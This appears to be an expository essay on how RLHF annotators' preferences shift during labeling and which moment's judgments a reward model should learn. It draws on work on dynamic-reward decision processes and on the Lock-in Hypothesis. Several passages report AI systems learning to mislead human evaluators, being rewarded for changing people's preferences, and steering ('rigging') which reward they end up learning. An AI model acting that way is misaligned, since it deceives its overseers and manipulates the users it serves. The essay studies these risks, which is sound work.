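|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to spot errors | Correct answer or fluent answer with an invented citation | 30%, 80% | −0.85 | 1.39 | 0.27 |
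| Grows tired of long answers | Thorough answer or concise answer | 80%, 20% | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Becomes used to offensive text | Polite joke or crude joke | 90%, 60% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 1.30 |

### Four candidates

The argument for learning from an annotator's first judgments is that they resemble a user's. Most users haven't just read 200 other answers, so if the reward should measure how good an answer seems to them, a fresh annotator is the best guide. This gives sensible results for long answers and offensive text. It fails for the invented citation, because a user who misses the error can still be harmed by relying on it. Also, some users read chatbot answers all day and may be as tired of long ones as an annotator late in labeling.

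Methods that discount older labels favor the annotator's latest judgments, which have more experience behind them. That experience is a reason to favor them only if it made the annotator a better judge, as it did in the citation example. An annotator who is bored after 200 long answers has learned little about what users need. Changes in how an annotator rates offensive text are harder to assess, because the annotator may have realized that most crude jokes are harmless or may have stopped noticing what would hurt other people.

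Averaging rewards over time suits a developer who thinks no moment's preferences should take priority. The rewards must be on the same scale, so that a gap of 1 means as much in week 4 as in week 1. The average also depends on how many comparisons the annotator makes before and after their preferences shift. If the annotator learns to spot errors after 20 of 200 comparisons, the correct answer's average lead over the invented citation is 1.16. If learning takes 180 comparisons, the average lead is −0.62, and the developer would reward the invented citation only because the project ended too soon after the annotator learned to spot errors.

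The remaining candidate is the judgment an annotator would make after practice or reflection. Developers who choose it assume that some conditions make people better judges, and that they can recognize those conditions without first deciding which answers are right. An annotator who has time to check sources will catch the citation, and one who has rested can reconsider the long answers. After reflecting on the crude joke, an annotator might decide either that the first reaction was prudish or that the later one was callous.

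Extra time alone may not be enough. In the kidney study, longer response times were associated with slightly less consistent choices, even after the researchers accounted for how hard each comparison was for the person. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations for people whose choices stayed complex and unstable. Their preferences may not have formed yet, in which case developers should keep asking and use later answers. Or they may prefer to weigh every case afresh, in which case developers could use their current answers and show them the contradictions. To find out which explanation applies, the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

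### Different qualities may need different moments

Practice improves judgments of accuracy, while a fresh eye seems better for offensive text. One reason is that annotators do different jobs when they judge different qualities. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne doesn't discuss changes during labeling, but each role suggests which moment to use:

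| Quality | Role Coyne recommends | Moment this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Evidence about facts | When annotators are practiced and rested |
| Offensiveness | Evidence about community standards | Before exposure makes annotators unlike the community |
| Style, such as tone | Mainly extending the developers' judgment | When annotators best understand what the developers want |
| Whether to take a stance on political controversies | Authority | While annotators still represent the public, perhaps after deliberation |

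Coyne recommends separate labeling procedures for separate qualities. A developer who did this could ask experienced annotators about accuracy and newcomers about offensiveness, instead of choosing one moment for everything. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against brevity or warmth. Coyne does not say how to do this, and those weights may be what changes during labeling.

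### Whether there is a preference to find

All four candidates may seem to assume that annotators have a real preference and that some moments reveal it better than others. That assumption could be mistaken if annotators construct their preferences when asked. Knowing r(a; h) for every history would then tell the developer what an annotator would say in every situation, but none of those answers would be the annotator's real view.

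This objection is strong for tone and length, where there may be no right answer beyond how people react. It is weak for an invented citation, because the source either exists or doesn't. Offensiveness falls in between, because an individual annotator may have no settled view of a joke, but there can still be a fact about how most people in a community would react.

Even when people construct their judgments, they can do so under better or worse conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research suggesting that people hold many considerations about a political topic and answer from whichever come to mind. If so, an annotator who has thought about both a joke's humor and its target draws on more of what they care about than one who has noticed only the humor. Ghafouri and colleagues also list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts what the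 person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. They treat these as matters of degree.

These four signs show how settled a preference is, but not whether a developer should adopt it. An annotator who has become thoroughly used to offensive text could show all of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related difficulty by arguing that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. For qualities with no independent standard, then, the developer is deciding what to reward and should defend that choice as a decision.

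### Dynamic-reward decision processes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice for an AI system that can change people's preferences. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step.

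Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, tastes and moods. The probabilities and rewards become

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s′ and θ′ are the states after the action. The AI can therefore change θ, and every θ has an opinion about every step, including steps taken when the person was in a different cognitive state. If no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The developer must then choose which θ evaluates which step.

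In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Leaving Bob alone for three steps earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 by his original ratings. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each step counts as he rates it at the time, so the AI should convert him. It earns 300 if only his final view counts, and −300 if only his initial view counts, in which case the AI should leave him alone.

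Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the starting view |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
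| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how θ develops | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can miss delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen cognitive state | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

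ParetoUD also rules out any policy that the AI could improve for one θ without making it worse for another. It permits only inaction for Bob, but it works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

An AI that maximizes people's initial reward may still change them. For example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10.

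Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. In another example, Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she is energized. Her case has exactly the same structure of states, actions and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would approve of influencing Diana and not Bob. A rule based only on that structure can't treat the two cases differently.

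A developer who uses a history-dependent reward model still has to choose which moment's preferences it should learn. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can represent a notion of alignment by including the full history in its state, but their proof assumes the developer has already chosen that notion. They also doubt that people have a single "true" reward function, and argue that developers couldn't measure it reliably even if it existed.

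### How annotators differ from Bob

Initial reward corresponds roughly to training on first judgments, final reward to training on the latest ones, and privileged reward to training on judgments made after reflection. But Bob is judging what happens to himself, while an annotator usually judges answers meant for someone else. Developers have reason to give shorter answers to a user who grows tired of long ones, but not to shorten users' answers because an annotator has grown tired, though they may owe the annotator a break. The reward model should learn the annotator's new preference only if it is evidence of what users want or need.

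Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward because annotators judge a response after reading it, when the text may already have swayed them. This comparison assumes that every annotator returns to the same cognitive state before each new response, but carry-over effects, fatigue and criteria drift violate that assumption. The comparison also treats each word or word fragment as a step. If a step is a whole response, the same training looks like myopic reward.

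Annotators and users can also be the same people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses and presumes that such choices train a later reward model. A user who has talked to one version of a chatbot for months may then help train the next version.

### When a model shapes its own annotators

A model's answers change what people like, those people label answers, and the labels train the next model. This feedback loop can strengthen a style even if training never rewards the model for changing people's preferences.

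Suppose annotators start with no preference between formal and chatty answers but come to like whatever they read most. If a share x of the current model's answers is formal, let the reward gap in favor of formal answers be 0.3 × (2x − 1). Developers use a penalty weight λ of 0.1 and train each new version from the same base model, which writes formally half the time. The next version's share of formal answers is then σ(0.3 × (2x − 1) / 0.1). A share that starts at 55% by chance rises to 57%, 61% and 66% over three rounds, and settles at about 93%. By then annotators choose a formal answer over a chatty one only 56% of the time. If familiarity had a third as much effect on the reward gap, the share would fall back to 50%.

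This calculation shows what could happen, but nobody has measured how strongly familiarity affects annotators. The closest evidence concerns users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how feedback between people and language models can reduce the diversity of beliefs. It also finds that the diversity of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, fell around the release of new model versions. The paper calls this partial support for its hypothesis, since other changes around the same time could have contributed. The conversations also don't show how people would label comparisons.

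Training can also directly reward a model for influencing annotators, and researchers have measured the effect on the judgments annotators are making at that moment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF. These results show that training can make errors more persuasive, but they don't show that evaluators' preferences changed afterwards.

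Training rewards a lasting change in a person only if it gives an answer credit for approval that comes later, after the answer has changed the person. Ordinary RLHF doesn't do this within a round, because the reward model stays fixed and scores each response without waiting to see how annotators label the next one. Training on a user's approval over a long conversation could do it. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simplified process with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. They prove that real-time reward favors influence over a long enough horizon if the changed person's average reward is higher than any the AI could earn without changing the person.

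Short horizons aren't a reliable safeguard. Clickbait gets an immediate reward and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system may favor it. Repeated retraining can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system approaches what long-term reinforcement learning would produce if it always picks the item with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as viewing time over a whole session, and developers keep retraining it on the results. This assumes accurate predictions and a stable environment. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) similarly warns that changing the training procedure can expose a previously inactive incentive to change users. In labeling, a developer might create such an incentive by repeatedly keeping whichever model version gets the best ratings from annotators who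 have worked with it for months.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn their reward while acting on it. It calls the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1, and the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine. The child learns nothing by asking the mother and does so only to select the easier goal, even if asking reduces the reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1.

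Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximize whatever reward people write on a note an hour from now could write the note itself. It would gain nothing from this if the instruction referred to what people would have written had they never turned it on. They prove that this definition makes the learning process impossible to influence, and they test it on a small grid with simulated agents.

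For labeling, the closest equivalent is to ask people who haven't used the model or its predecessors. But these newcomers lack the practice that helps annotators catch an invented citation. Developers could give them that practice on text written by people, so they don't get used to the model's style while learning. They would still get used to it as they compared the model's answers, so each person could label only a limited number.
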